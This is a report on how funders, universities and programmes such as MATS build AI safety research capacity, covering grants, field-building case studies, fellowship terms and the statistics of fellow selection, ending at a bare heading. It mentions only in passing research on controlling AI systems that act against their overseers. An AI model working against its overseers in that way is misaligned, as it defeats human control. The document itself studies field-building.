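# Building AI safety research capacity through academic networks and funded programmes

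## What research capacity consists of and why funders try to build it

AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, whether the harm comes from system failure, misuse or loss of human control. A few small institutes worked on the subject in the 2000s, and since 2015 philanthropists, universities and governments have paid to enlarge the field. They pay for research capacity, meaning the people, skills and institutions (posts, laboratories, funds, computing) that a field has for producing research.

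Funders can commission specific AI safety results only if they know which ones are needed. Open Philanthropy, the American funder that became Coefficient Giving in late 2025, did not think anyone knew this when it explained a grant it made in 2015. Its staff thought it was too early to be confident about which research directions would matter once AI systems became advanced enough to be dangerous. They therefore wanted experts from many backgrounds to try different approaches, and they counted developing the field as a benefit of the grant, alongside the research itself.

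### Where programmes draw the boundary

Funders agree on the broad definition but apply it very differently. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI and funds research, runs a grant scheme called the Alignment Project. According to UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, the scheme funds work on "safety and security risks from misaligned AI systems", meaning systems whose aims differ from what their developers intended. A project must address either how to stop AI systems from taking actions that endanger collective security, even when they try to, or how to design systems that do not try.

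ELSA's *Facing the Grand Challenges of Secure and Safe AI* (2023) sets a much wider boundary. The European Union charged the ELSA consortium with building a network of excellence, a funded group of existing institutes that share a research agenda, training, exchanges and tools. ELSA's agenda names three challenges: "robustness guarantees and certificates", "privacy-preserving and robust collaborative learning", and "human control mechanisms for the ethical and secure use of AI". It covers applications including health, autonomous driving and cybersecurity, and treats legal and ethical research as indispensable.

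A system is robust if it keeps behaving as intended when its inputs are unusual or hostile. A driving system that misreads a road sign because someone has put a sticker on it lacks robustness. A misaligned system, by contrast, may handle every input competently and still pursue something nobody wanted. A project on how hospitals can train a shared model without exposing patients' records clearly fits ELSA's agenda, but would be hard to fit under either of AISI's questions.

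Individual researchers define AI safety in still other ways. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a safe system as legible (people can understand its internal workings), steerable (they can change its behaviour predictably) and cooperative with humans and other AI systems. Researchers still dispute which definition is right, and any count of AI safety researchers depends on the one used.

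### People, skills and institutions

The number of researchers is the easiest part of capacity to measure, usually in full-time equivalents (FTE), where two half-time researchers count as one. Skills, which are harder to measure, include choosing a question that can be answered, designing an experiment or a proof, and telling a real result from one produced by the method itself. The institutional base consists of the posts, laboratories, computing and administrative arrangements that allow, for example, a professor to admit a doctoral student.

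The parts of research capacity can grow or shrink separately. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, was planned to last three years and lasted nineteen. By FHI's own account, the Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Its researchers kept their skills, and FHI expected its alumni to continue the work at Oxford and elsewhere, but the field lost an organisation that could hire people and raise money in its own name.

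Funding can build some parts of research capacity faster than others. A grant can pay for computing within weeks and for a doctoral student within a year or so. Supervisors take much longer, because they must have done research before they can teach it. They need a doctorate, some years of independent work and then a post that allows them to take students, and a larger budget does not shorten any of these steps.

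Funders ran into this shortage early. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI 2016* explains a grant to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook. The funder's staff wrote that he seemed more focused on reducing the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic they knew of. Two years later, the volunteers behind the first AI Safety Camp, a short research retreat for newcomers, listed a shortage of experts who could train people among the problems they hoped to ease. The camp's co-founder Linda Linsefors and a co-author reported that many senior researchers were slow to answer emails asking them to advise its teams.

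One way to ease the shortage is to persuade experienced researchers in neighbouring fields to change subject. Levine tries this with mathematicians, ending each section of his survey with an open problem that needs no background in AI safety. This is quicker than training new supervisors, but a grant-maker cannot easily tell whether the researchers have really changed subject. A year and a half after the 2015 grants began, Open Philanthropy had become more worried about proposals that nominally address AI safety while continuing work the researchers would have done anyway. Funding such proposals increases the number of experienced people counted as working in the field but may add very little research.

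### A model of growth

The size of a field depends on how many people leave as well as on how many enter. The simplest way to write this down is a stock-and-flow model:

S(t+1) = S(t)(1 − a) + E

Here S(t) is the number of researchers in year t, a is the share who leave each year and E is the number who enter each year. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, 10% leave each year and 200 enter. After one year, 900 of the original researchers remain, and the entrants bring the total to 1,100. With the same a and E, the field has 1,190 people after two years and 1,271 after three. Growth slows even though recruitment stays constant, because 10% of a larger field is more people. It stops when departures equal entrants, at S = E/a, which is 2,000 in this example.

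Suppose a funder can either double the number of entrants to 400 a year or halve the annual departure rate to 5%. Either choice would eventually bring the field to 4,000 researchers. After one year, however, the field would have 1,300 researchers with the extra recruitment and 1,150 with the better retention, so anyone who judges by next year's head count will favour recruitment.

The model treats all researchers as interchangeable, so it leaves out the need for experienced supervisors. Suppose that people can supervise after five years in the field and that each intake loses 10% of its remaining members every year. Of this year's 200 entrants, about 118 will still be in the field after five years (200 × 0.9⁵). If each supervisor can take on two newcomers a year, 200 entrants need 100 supervisors and 400 entrants need 200. A funder who doubles the number of places next year must find the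 extra 100 supervisors among people who are already experienced. E is therefore limited by past recruitment as well as current funding.

### The first grants, centres and training programmes

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run non-profit in Boston, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Elon Musk then gave $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge reported the donation on 15 January and expected most of the money to go to technical research (CSER, 2015). FLI distributed the first part through an open call, a competition in which a funder names a subject and researchers propose projects. Open Philanthropy regarded these grants as the first set explicitly meant to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety.

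The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant programme for AI safety drew nearly 300 applicants. The announcement of 1 July 2015, reproduced in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), named 37 winning teams and a total of about $7 million. Roughly $6 million of this was to come from Musk's gift. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 after its staff concluded that promising proposals would otherwise go unfunded. The institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* puts the first round at $6.5 million, possibly because the July figure was for planned awards. The winning teams' subjects included systems that learn human preferences by observation, the economic effects of AI, and the control of autonomous weapons.

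The money was spread over 37 teams and up to three years, so individual grants were small. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the alignment of very capable AI, won $250,000 over three years for its research programme. According to MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers*, this would pay for workshops and "a few person-years of research". Several other projects had about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected a single graduate student to cost. The organisers had advised finalists that bids below $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Open Philanthropy suspected that this pressure to keep budgets low had helped deter some strong proposals from leading institutions, and that it might partly explain why few winners worked on deep learning, already a leading topic in AI research.

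After a year and a half, FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or taken part in, which are measures of activity. Open Philanthropy also tried to judge the projects themselves, but without much confidence because its staff had not evaluated them in depth. Four of the 37 projects seemed to them particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine more looked worth funding and unlikely to have happened without the call. Another eight grants had gone to people or organisations in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, and the staff thought it somewhat likely that these recipients would have done similar work anyway. Open Philanthropy was assessing a programme it had co-funded, though its assessment was not especially favourable.

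The call also paid for a new Oxford-Cambridge centre on AI policy. In 2016, Open Philanthropy made a larger university grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch Russell's centre at Berkeley. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) dates the award to 29 August. The grant provided about $1.1 million a year, while Russell thought the centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy hoped that the centre would make it easier for researchers to learn about the subject and consider a career in it, and would give the work a recognised place within machine learning. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* lists a renewal of $11,955,246 over another five years to expand research and student training.

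Training outside universities began on a smaller scale. MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that teaches reasoning skills, ran a summer programme for prospective researchers from 2015. The 2016 edition lasted 16 days and had 14 attendees, including undergraduates, startup founders and assistant professors. According to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016), the previous year's programme helped identify one full-time and two part-time researchers whom the institute later hired. Three hires is a small number, but a noticeable one for a field made up of small groups.

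The first AI Safety Camp, held in Gran Canaria in April 2018, had no teachers. The organisers accepted 25 people, of whom 21 came, and five teams prepared online for about six weeks before working together for ten days. The camp cost €11,572, or about €550 per participant, excluding items that the organisers paid for themselves. Linsefors and her co-author reported that within a month one team had obtained funding to continue and at least two participants had changed their career plans towards AI safety. Many of the others were already junior researchers or had made up their minds beforehand, so their later careers are weak evidence of the camp's effect.

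### How funders built other fields

Open Philanthropy got the idea of a Berkeley centre partly from studying how other young fields had grown. Its staff had the impression that new academic centres were a very common part of successful philanthropic efforts. Muehlhauser (2017) published the results of the study in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*. His main finding was that funders had already tried most of the obvious methods (workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships, centres, calls for proposals) and that these often work.

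Muehlhauser examined the case of bioethics most closely. From the late 1960s through the 1970s, philanthropists and other early funders provided $10–20 million that helped establish the first bioethics institutes in the United States. One of them, the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. Its early staff wrote a textbook that medical schools adopted when they began to require ethics courses. Timing mattered as much as money, because new treatments and research scandals had created a demand for ethical analysis, which American doctors had largely left to others. Muehlhauser thought the field would have grown much more slowly without the early funders, though he found it hard to know for sure.

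The John A. Hartford Foundation set out to expand geriatrics, the medicine of old age, by directly addressing its shortage of teachers. It funded doctoral and postdoctoral researchers and new centres, and trained both practitioners and the people who would teach them. It also worked with grantees to add geriatric questions to medical licensing examinations, which gave medical schools a reason to teach the subject. By 2012 it had made 560 grants in geriatrics worth $451 million, far more than the early funders of bioethics spent, even after adjusting for inflation.

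Henry Manne did much of the early work of building law and economics, the field that applies economic analysis to legal rules. He ran seminars for law professors and judges, founded a university centre and set up fellowships that put economists through law school. Of the 33 fellows, 16 obtained academic posts. The John M. Olin Foundation then paid for programmes at elite law schools, and other schools followed. Muehlhauser takes this history from the political scientist Steven Teles, who warns against copying it because the successful projects addressed particular weaknesses of one movement at one time.

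Cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology (building objects atom by atom) grew very slowly despite decades of philanthropic support. Advocates of both sought public attention before they had done much technical work, and they disparaged scientists in neighbouring fields, who responded by excluding them. Muehlhauser was very unsure how much this behaviour affected growth, since the central claims of both fields may be infeasible. Even so, the two cases make the early AI safety funders' preference for established academics easier to understand.

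The cases offer funders only limited guidance. Muehlhauser chose them mostly because they resembled AI safety as it stood in mid-2016 and because good histories existed, and he described everything except the bioethics study as quick and impressionistic. Cases chosen this way cannot yield a success rate. Academic centres are common among the successful fields, but this does not show that centres cause success unless failed fields had fewer of them. The histories do support the claim that the ordinary tools can work, over decades and usually with help from events that no funder controlled.

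### The main mechanisms

AI safety funders now use most of these tools, along with some that depend on governments.

| Mechanism | Who pays | Who takes part | How long it lasts | Intended product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short camp or summer programme | Foundations, individual donors | Students, junior researchers, career changers | 10 to 16 days in the early examples | A first project, contacts, future hires |
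| Mentored fellowship (paid research under an established researcher) | Mainly foundations | Newcomers and their mentors | About three months | Research skills and a route to a post |
| University posts and centres | Foundations, universities, governments | Professors, postdoctoral researchers, doctoral students | Five years per grant at Berkeley | Supervisors and lasting posts |
| Network of excellence | The European Union | Existing institutes | Several years | A shared agenda, training, exchanges and tools |
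| Open call | Foundations, governments | Research teams, often from other fields | One to three years in the 2015 call | New results and experienced entrants |
| National programme | Governments | AI safety institutes, universities | Several years, subject to budgets | Domestic research groups and testing expertise |
| Regional network | Foundations, governments at home and abroad | Researchers with few senior colleagues nearby | Varies | Local supervisors, contacts and posts |

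## Introductory courses and mentored fellowships

Newcomers to AI safety research commonly complete several short programmes before getting a job in the field. A typical sequence is an introductory course, a technical bootcamp, a part-time project, a full-time mentored fellowship and a funded extension of the fellowship. People skip or repeat steps, and some go straight into a fellowship from a doctorate or an engineering career. The fellowship is usually a newcomer's first full-time work under an experienced researcher, so it depends more than the earlier steps on supervisors, who are scarce.

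### From a first course to a fellowship

BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that teaches mainly online, runs introductory courses on technical AI safety and on AI governance, in which participants read set texts and discuss them in groups. MATS, a non-profit fellowship in Berkeley and London, refers to these courses in its guide for summer 2026 applicants. MATS (2026) described an ideal applicant as someone who understands the field as well as a person who has completed one of the courses, and who has either done technical research, generally at postgraduate level, or has a background in policy. It encouraged people who did not fit this description to apply anyway.

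A course can teach the main arguments and research directions, but running experiments on a neural network takes practice. ARENA, a bootcamp in London, teaches the machine-learning engineering that such experiments require. SPAR, a remote programme, offers part-time mentored projects that people can combine with a job or a degree. AI Safety Camp, which began with the 2018 retreat in Gran Canaria, also organises part-time team projects.

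Naci Cankaya took several of these steps. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, he has a master's degree in physics from Aachen and studied AI hardware and its supply chains under one mentor at SPAR and another at MATS. He now works at MIRI on ways to verify how others develop and use AI, which international agreements on AI would need. Nina Panickssery was a MATS fellow in summer 2023, joined Anthropic as a research scientist and has since mentored several SPAR and MATS cohorts. She was supervising newcomers within about three years of her own fellowship, so a capable entrant can help to relieve the shortage of mentors fairly quickly. MATS chose both people to advertise the programme, so their careers may not be typical.

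MATS used to do more teaching. Its fellows took a course called Alignment 201 until the winter of 2023–24, when the organisers replaced it with discussions of AI safety strategy. That winter, only the prospective fellows of Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of AI models at Google DeepMind, did a month of remote training. It ended in a research sprint that helped Nanda decide whom to admit. MATS now advises people who want a structured curriculum with clear assignments to reconsider applying. Fellows can attend workshops and seminars, but they spend most of their time on a research project.

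### What fellows receive

The main MATS programme lasts 10 to 12 weeks, and fellows normally work 40 hours a week. Most work in Berkeley, some in London and a few remotely. MATS provides an office and covers housing, meals and travel. About half of the fellows are international, and MATS offers visa support to those who come to the United States.

MATS changed its payment terms for fellows twice within a year. It offered the summer 2026 cohort a fixed sum for the whole programme, then announced monthly rates for the autumn cohort and higher monthly rates for the winter 2027 cohort.

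| | Summer 2026 | Autumn 2026 | Winter 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | June to August | 28 September to 4 December | 19 January to 10 April |
| Length | 12 weeks | 10 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Stipend | $15,000 in total | $5,000 a month | $6,400 a month |
| Computing budget | $12,000 in total | $8,000 a month | Up to $16,000 a month for technical work, $8,000 for other work |

Computing accounts for most of the increase. A summer fellow had about $4,000 a month for computing, a quarter of the new technical maximum. Fellows who train or test large models need this money to run experiments at a realistic scale. Without it, they would depend on whatever computing resources their mentor's employer could lend them.

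MATS paid fellows $40 an hour in summer 2023, then asked alumni for the lowest stipend they would have accepted, according to its report on the following winter's programme. The average answer was $2,160 a month, or $13.50 an hour, and 35% would have come for nothing. MATS and AI Safety Support, the charity that paid the stipends, settled on $30 an hour, which would have satisfied 85% of the alumni and saved enough to fund about 18 more places. MATS recognised that the survey missed anyone for whom $40 an hour was too little, since they had never become alumni. It had heard of one person whom the lower rate put off, but a programme can't easily count such people.

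The number of fellows has grown along with the budget. MATS had 63 fellows in the winter of 2023–24 and 77 a year later. MATS's *Summer 2026* announced the programme's largest cohort yet, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The 2026 autumn cohort was MATS's first in that season and completed its move from two cohorts a year to three. It also added tracks for biosecurity and for people who want to found organisations. If every cohort were as large as the summer one, MATS would admit 360 fellows a year.

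### Mentors and research managers

MATS chooses its mentors first, and the mentors then choose their fellows. Staff call this a "chain of trust", because they are not experts in every kind of research they support. For winter 2024–25, MATS recruited 12 advisers from non-profits, AI companies, policy institutes and grant-makers to rate prospective mentors out of ten. MATS generally accepted those who averaged 7 or more, and chose among those between 5 and 7 to keep the research varied. Advisers had to declare conflicts of interest, and MATS ignored any ratings they gave themselves.

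The ratings changed the mix of subjects. Of the 24 applicants who worked on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), 7 became mentors, compared with 11 of the 18 who worked on oversight and control (how people can supervise and restrain AI systems). MATS had already said that it wanted less interpretability, after the subject featured in 52% of presentations the previous winter. One reader objected that outsiders could not check the chain of trust from summary statistics about anonymous advisers. MATS later named ten of the twelve advisers, including Nanda and Anthropic's Ethan Perez, who both also mentor at MATS.

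That winter, 87 researchers applied to mentor and asked for a total of 223 fellows, when MATS had planned for 80. The shortage of supervisors probably persists despite this interest because supervising takes time away from research. In the winter of 2023–24, 95% of mentors said that the time for one more fellow would come out of their own projects. Many researchers are willing to supervise a few people for a few months, particularly if someone else provides the money, housing and administration, but the field loses some of their research. MATS had also begun to assign more fellows to each mentor. The median fellow in winter 2024–25 shared a mentor with two others, compared with one other the summer before.

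Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus written messages, but arrangements vary considerably. The Alignment Research Center, a Berkeley non-profit that seeks mathematical explanations of neural networks, hosts its fellows in its own office, where two or three hours a week with a mentor is fairly common. A group that builds tests of defensive cybersecurity assigns the direction of the project, while several other mentors decide it with the fellow in the first weeks. Fellows traditionally submit a research plan midway through the programme and present their results at a symposium at the end.

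A fellow who gets stuck between these meetings can turn to a research manager, who meets most fellows and mentors weekly. Research managers help plan projects, get stalled projects moving and prepare grant applications, and sometimes coach fellows on productivity or careers. MATS introduced these support staff in the winter of 2022–23, partly so that fellows could discuss problems they would not take to the mentor who evaluated their work.

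The evidence that research management helps comes from participants' estimates. In the winter 2023–24 survey, the median fellow valued it at $1,000 and the median mentor at $3,000, and both thought they had accomplished about 10% more because of it. The median fellow also estimated gaining ten productive hours. But 10% of a ten-week full-time programme would be 40 hours, so at least one of the fellows' two figures was evidently a guess.

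On a ten-point scale, fellows that winter also reported gains of 1.93 points in breadth of knowledge, 1.53 in technical depth and 1.35 in research taste (judgment about what to investigate and when to stop). Mentors thought that 77% of the 56 fellows they evaluated could write a first-author paper for a leading conference within a year. Without similar estimates for people who did not take part, it is hard to tell how much of this ability the fellowship produced.

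### Extensions and residencies

Ten or twelve weeks is a short time to finish a research project. At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, over 60% of fellows saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in the field. MATS therefore lets fellows apply for an extension. Almost all of those who stayed on in 2024 told MATS they had only begun to build momentum during the main programme and were far from publishable results.

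The 2024 extension lasted four months, and MATS accepted 36 of the 50 fellows who applied. Almost half worked remotely, mostly for visa or personal reasons. MATS's review of the extension reported that about 75% of the fellows had published something, counting blog posts and code as well as papers. The review says in one place that 57% of all the fellows had a peer-reviewed paper, but in another that 57% of those who had published did, which would be about 43% of all the fellows. Five months after the extension, 3 of the 18 former fellows who answered a survey had no paid work, which MATS blamed partly on its failure to prepare them for leaving.

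MATS extensions now last 6 to 12 months. To get one, fellows need their mentor's endorsement, and reviewers assess their research plans and presentations without knowing whose they are. About 80% of those who apply for an extension receive one, and about 75% of all fellows continue. Fellows from the winter 2027 cohort will receive $7,680 a month. MATS calculated that extensions account for about 60% of the time people spend in its programme, so describing MATS as a 12-week fellowship leaves out more than half of that time.

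The amount of supervision that three cohorts a year will require also depends on the extensions. If each cohort has 120 fellows and 75% of them stay on, 270 people a year begin an extension. About 135 people are in one at any time if extensions last six months, and 270 if they last a year. Fellows on extensions need less of a mentor's time than new fellows do, but MATS has to find that time on top of the hours each new cohort needs.

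In August 2026 MATS opened applications for a residency of 6 to 24 months for people who already have a substantial body of work, with up to 30 places a year. One track is for academics and industry researchers who want to move into AI safety from a neighbouring field, another offers a two-year staff position, and a third supports people who are founding an organisation or a research agenda. MATS is thus trying to recruit experienced researchers, some of whom could become supervisors sooner than the beginners it also trains. The track for people from neighbouring fields is also open to MATS alumni who are "temporarily unable to join a frontier lab", so part of the residency's purpose is to support trained people who have not yet found the post they want.

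### Fellowships with AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI run their own safety fellowships, and their staff also mentor at MATS, which groups fellows and mentors who share a research agenda into streams. The closest collaboration is in what MATS calls the megastream, which covers a wide range of experimental work, including tests of whether people can control an AI system that works against them. Candidates can apply to all of the megastream's mentors with one application.

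At the start of the summer 2026 programme, Anthropic was to hold a session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research (a non-profit that works mainly on AI control) and other organisations would propose projects. Fellows would then have about a week to try projects before stating their preferences, and the organisers would assign projects in the second week. The researcher who proposed a project would normally become its main mentor and make the important decisions about it.

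Company mentors can give fellows resources and contacts that a newcomer would struggle to get elsewhere. Dan Valentine, a former fellow who now works at Anthropic, recalled that his mentor helped his team get access to more models, a large computing budget and introductions to future collaborators. In return, the companies get research assistance and several months to judge possible recruits. MATS advertises the megastream as a frequent route to jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI and Redwood. The arrangement gives the companies considerable influence over which questions new researchers learn to ask, although fellows may also propose projects.

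Newcomers who would rather not work with a company have other options, both within MATS and outside it. Constellation, a shared office for AI safety groups in Berkeley, ran the Astra Fellowship and a visiting researcher programme at the same time as MATS in the winter of 2023–24. Constellation adopted the same rate of $30 an hour. Some MATS mentors said they would otherwise have mentored for another programme, so the fellowships compete for mentors as well as applicants.

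### How MATS selected its summer 2026 fellows

MATS admitted 15% of 429 applicants in the winter of 2023–24, and individual mentors accepted between 2.6% and 33%. Staff said they would "rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admitting a weak participant", because a weak one would use up a mentor's time. They added that applicants who narrowly missed a place were generally quite talented.

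Applicants to MATS for summer 2026 first filled in a general form, which took one or two hours, and chose broad tracks, such as theory or policy. Those who advanced then applied to particular streams, which could require references, a coding or work test, and an interview. MATS barred applicants from using language models to write any part of the application, except in tests that allowed it.

Further details come from *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an anonymous website dated 10 May 2026 that contains 31 statistical analyses. It sits on a general hosting service, not on MATS's own site, and no MATS publication is known to link to it or claim it. The author writes like an insider with access to application records, and some numbers fit what MATS has published. For example, the author had mentors' ratings of 76 people in the seventh cohort, for which MATS reported 77 fellows. The technical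 notes refer to an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, so a language model probably helped to write the analyses. This evidence doesn't establish that MATS published them, and the figures deserve much less trust than those MATS has released under its own name.

According to this account, a language model screened the initial applications and then graded the remaining ones against written criteria. Applicants who reached the last stage chose their streams, and the mentors in those streams ranked them. The text gives figures of about 2,200 applicants, 600 people at the last stage, 120 offers and 63 people on a waiting list, but the table in *How many applicants made it to each stage?* has somewhat different numbers.

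| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the last stage | 804 | 36.5% |
| At least one stream considered them further | 519 | 23.6% |
| At least one stream ranked them | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |
| Joined the waiting list | 63 | 2.9% |

The difference between 600 and 804 may arise because a high score was not the only way to reach the last stage. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* counts 133 people whom the organisers added because they were recommended for particular streams, and another 14 with very high results in a coding test. These would explain most of the gap, but not all.

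In the empirical track, for experimental work on AI models, the score that decided most places at the last stage was:

Score = 0.50 × m × R + 0.35 × T + 0.15 × P

R stands for research skills, T for technical execution and P for soft skills. The multiplier m depends on how closely the applicant's research experience matches the streams they applied to. It is 1.0 for a direct match, 0.85 for an adjacent field and 0.60 for a distant one. Technical execution is a weighted average of machine-learning engineering (50%), software engineering (30%) and mathematics (20%).

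The actual scores ran from 0 to 4, but this example uses a ten-point scale to make the formula's effect easier to see. An applicant who scores 7 for machine-learning engineering, 8 for software engineering and 6 for mathematics gets a technical mark of 3.5 + 2.4 + 1.2 = 7.1. If they also score 8 for research and 6 for soft skills, their total is 4.0 + 2.485 + 0.9 = 7.385 with directly relevant experience, 6.785 with experience in an adjacent field and 5.785 with experience in a distant field.

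The penalty for distant experience is therefore 1.6 points, which this applicant could not recover through technical skill, since raising the technical mark from 7.1 to a perfect 10 would add only about one point. MATS says it looks for talented people whom traditional routes overlook, but this formula would have favoured those who had already done similar research. It would also have made an earlier part-time project in the field more valuable. The anonymous author found that references from people at AI safety organisations were more strongly associated with selection than any other kind of reference, and such projects are one way to obtain them.

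The exact weights seem to have mattered little. *Are the composite weights right?* compares the official weights, which were set by judgment, with alternatives. It uses the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen applicant ranked by a stream has a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant ranked by none. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Among 480 people at the last stage, the official weights reached 0.674, equal weights for all five components reached 0.675, and weights fitted to the data reached 0.710, a difference small enough to be chance.

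### How well applications predict performance

Among applicants to the empirical track who reached the last stage, the score had an AUC of 0.68. The AUC across all applicants was 0.82, but *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* explains why this figure is misleading. Most people with low scores never reached the mentors who did the ranking, so the cut-off itself produced much of the relationship. The 0.68 measures only how far the score agreed with mentors' choices, and mentors can choose badly, even though some streams used work tests or interviews as well as written applications.

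A more demanding test is whether applications predict how mentors rate fellows after working with them. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* covers the three cohorts before summer 2026, because the summer 2026 fellows had not yet been rated. The inputs included a coding test, education and, in the later two cohorts, reviewers' marks for publications and other qualities. They accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in the three cohorts (R² of 0.08, 0.34 and 0.26).

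The text of the analysis puts this at under 25% in every cohort, but its own table shows 25% or more for two of the three. The table lists 57, 67 and 55 fellows, while an overview of the same analyses lists 37, 58 and 55. Samples this small also exaggerate R², because a model with many inputs will fit some of the noise. In the first cohort, three to five inputs unrelated to the ratings would produce an R² of about 0.05 to 0.09 on average, so the 0.08 is no evidence of any prediction. In the other two, seven to nine unrelated inputs would produce about 0.11 to 0.17. The real predictive power among fellows was probably well below the published figures.

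Mentors' ratings are an imperfect measure. They covered four qualities, including research execution and knowledge of AI safety, but mentors who rated a fellow highly on one tended to do so on all four, so the ratings may mostly reflect a general impression. A fellow can also do badly because the project was a poor choice or because they did not get on with the mentor, and no application form could reveal that in advance.

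MATS began using CodeSignal, a commercial test of programming ability, for the winter of 2023–24, at Perez's suggestion, so that mentors would not have to test applicants themselves. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that scores predicted admission to three later cohorts with AUCs between 0.70 and 0.78. This is unsurprising, since the selectors could see the scores. The scores' correlations with mentors' ratings were all close to zero (−0.11, −0.18 and +0.02). Its anonymous author concluded from these correlations that MATS should drop the test or give it less weight.

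### Why admitted fellows cannot settle the question

That conclusion doesn't account for range restriction, a statistical effect that occurs whenever researchers study only people admitted by a test. If everyone admitted has a high score, the differences between their scores are small, and other influences on performance outweigh them. The test can look useless among fellows even if it separated them well from the other applicants.

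A standard formula shows how large the effect can be:

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation between score and performance among all applicants, r′ is the correlation among those admitted, and u is the spread of scores among those admitted divided by the spread among all applicants. Suppose scores follow a bell curve, r is 0.50 and a programme admits the top 5% by score. Then u is about 0.37, r′ is 0.21, and R² drops from 0.25 to about 0.04. In a cohort of 70 people, a correlation of 0.21 is hard to distinguish from zero.

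MATS's published figures show signs of this restriction. In the winter of 2023–24, 40% of accepted fellows had a perfect coding score, compared with 15% of applicants. The test could not distinguish between fellows with full marks, however much their abilities differed. The restriction was milder than in the example because mentors did not select fellows on the test alone.

Mentors' use of other evidence also distorts the correlation. A mentor who accepts someone with a poor coding score has presumably seen another strength, perhaps an excellent paper. Fellows with low scores will therefore tend to have unusual strengths elsewhere, while some with perfect scores will have been accepted largely because of those scores. This can make the correlation among fellows negative even when programming skill helps everyone, whereas range restriction alone would only shrink a positive correlation. The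 results for the three cohorts therefore give some reason to doubt that the test adds much once a mentor has read the whole application, but they do not show that it is useless for reducing 2,000 applicants to a few hundred.

Another of the analyses has the same limitation, as its author acknowledges. Applicants to the megastream took a five-hour take-home test that its mentors had designed separately from MATS's score. *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found a correlation of only 0.05 (margin of error −0.17 to 0.26) between the test and the score among 87 people, all of whom had already passed several rounds of selection. Another comparison might have avoided this problem, but its two groups were not comparable. Streams ranked 5 of the 14 people who reached the last stage because of their coding results, and none of the 14 lowest scorers among those who had advanced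 in the usual way. However, the coding group averaged 2.55 on the four-point scale, slightly above the average for the stage, while the lowest scorers averaged 0.06.

American medical schools have studied a similar selection problem with far more data. Their MD-PhD programmes take about eight years and train doctors for careers in research. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues (2025), in *Admissions to MD-PhD programs*, used a survey of 4,659 alumni of 80 programmes and more detailed records from two of them, covering 593 entrants. They asked whether university grades, medical admission test scores, time out between degrees and personal characteristics predicted how long students took to finish, where they later worked and how much of their time they gave to research. For most of these questions, they fitted a statistical model to 70% of the sample and tested it on the other 30%.

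None of the measures usefully predicted these outcomes, alone or in combination. This held even when the researchers compared only people in the top and bottom fifths for grades or test scores. For the two programmes with detailed records, they added the admissions committees' overall scores, which took account of interviews, but still could not predict who would drop out or how much students would publish. They suspected that a student's publications depended more on the mentor and the project than on anything in the application.

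This is better evidence than the analyses of MATS's fellows, because it has named authors, the sample is many times larger and admission was less selective. Each year about 1,800 people apply to MD-PhD programmes and 700 enrol, whereas MATS made offers to about one applicant in eighteen. The alumni's grades also ranged widely, from 2.09 to a perfect 4.00. But the study included only people who had been admitted, and Brass and colleagues noted that the range of committee scores may have been too narrow to reveal a relationship. Students with low grades had presumably impressed the committees in some other way. The alumni survey also left out anyone who did not graduate.

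The medical study and the MATS analyses agree, but they share a weakness, which limits how much confidence their agreement adds. They still cast doubt on whether selectors can reliably rank serious candidates. MATS's 63 waiting-list applicants may have been about as promising as many of the 126 who received offers. A programme could test this by admitting a few people at random from below its cut-off and asking mentors to rate them without seeing their scores. Each such place would displace someone the selectors preferred, which is a serious drawback for a programme that cannot fund all the fellows its mentors want.

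## Doctoral places, academic posts and university laboratories

A fellowship of 10 or 12 weeks gives a newcomer one project, which is often unfinished when the programme ends. Universities can keep a newcomer in research for years and award a degree that employers recognise. They also teach undergraduates, some of whom first learn about AI safety in a lecture course. Their permanent academics can supervise successive intakes of students and usually keep their jobs when a grant runs out.

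A four-year doctorate lasts about 17 times as long as a 12-week fellowship. The extra time is useful partly because applications predict performance poorly. A student can choose a bad question, notice the mistake and start again, and employers can later judge several pieces of work instead of one. But a student who is unsuited to research may take years to find out.

Doctoral students also earn little. For 2024–25, King's College London expected to pay a student in AI £21,237 (about £1,770 a month), including a London supplement. MATS offers its winter 2027 fellows $6,400 a month, more than twice as much at recent exchange rates. The doctoral student has four years of funding and pays no tuition fees, but a capable programmer may still find the fellowship more attractive.

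### The Safe and Trusted AI centre

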